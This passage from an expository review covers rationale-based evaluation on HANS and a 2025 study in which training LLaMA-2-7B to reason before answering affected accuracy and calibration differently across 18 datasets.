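Neither Fayyaz and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues tested quotes on HANS, where masking would be hard to interpret. Nearly every word of "The actor was paid by the judge" is evidence about who paid whom, so masking a complete quote would leave the premise almost empty. Swapping "actor" and "judge" would leave an ordinary sentence, but it would test only the answer, not the quote, because the right quote contains the same words either way.

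### Training a model to reason before it answers

If quotes chosen after the answer have little influence on it, one alternative is to train the model to write its reasons first. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 datasets in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. Their rationales are reasoning steps, not spans copied from the input. GPT-3.5 wrote them for 20,000 training examples per dataset, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B either on answers alone or on the reasoning followed by the answer.

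Reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped on two sets of science exam questions. Accuracy fell on all but one of the other 12 datasets. These include two NLI datasets, ANLI and CommitmentBank, so accuracy must have fallen on at least one of them.

The content of the reasoning seems to cause the loss. On three of the datasets, none of them NLI, replacing the reasoning with meaningless placeholders of the same length removed the loss. Zhu and colleagues also read 100 cases that only the model trained on answers got right. In 57 of them the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question.

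Reliability improved more often than accuracy did. Zhu and colleagues measured it by expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. They sort the N answers into groups B_m by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20. Confidence here is the share of ten sampled attempts that gave the same answer. Compared with training on answers alone, reasoning reduced the damage that training does to calibration on 12 of the 18 datasets. The two effects were closely related:

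improvement in calibration ≈ 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.046

By this estimate, calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about six points. Better calibration could be worth a small loss of accuracy in a system whose users need to know when to check an answer.

The gains were largest on the datasets where the model trained on answers alone did worst. The paper prints the slope of this relation as positive, but a positive slope would predict gains on every dataset, which contradicts the paper's results. With a negative slope, the expected gain falls to zero when that model's accuracy reaches about 84%.

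LLaMA-2-7B dates from 2023 and learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so these results may not apply to current models that learn to reason in other ways. Grok 4.7 had the highest ANLI score of the eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, but it cannot run without reasoning, so its score doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.
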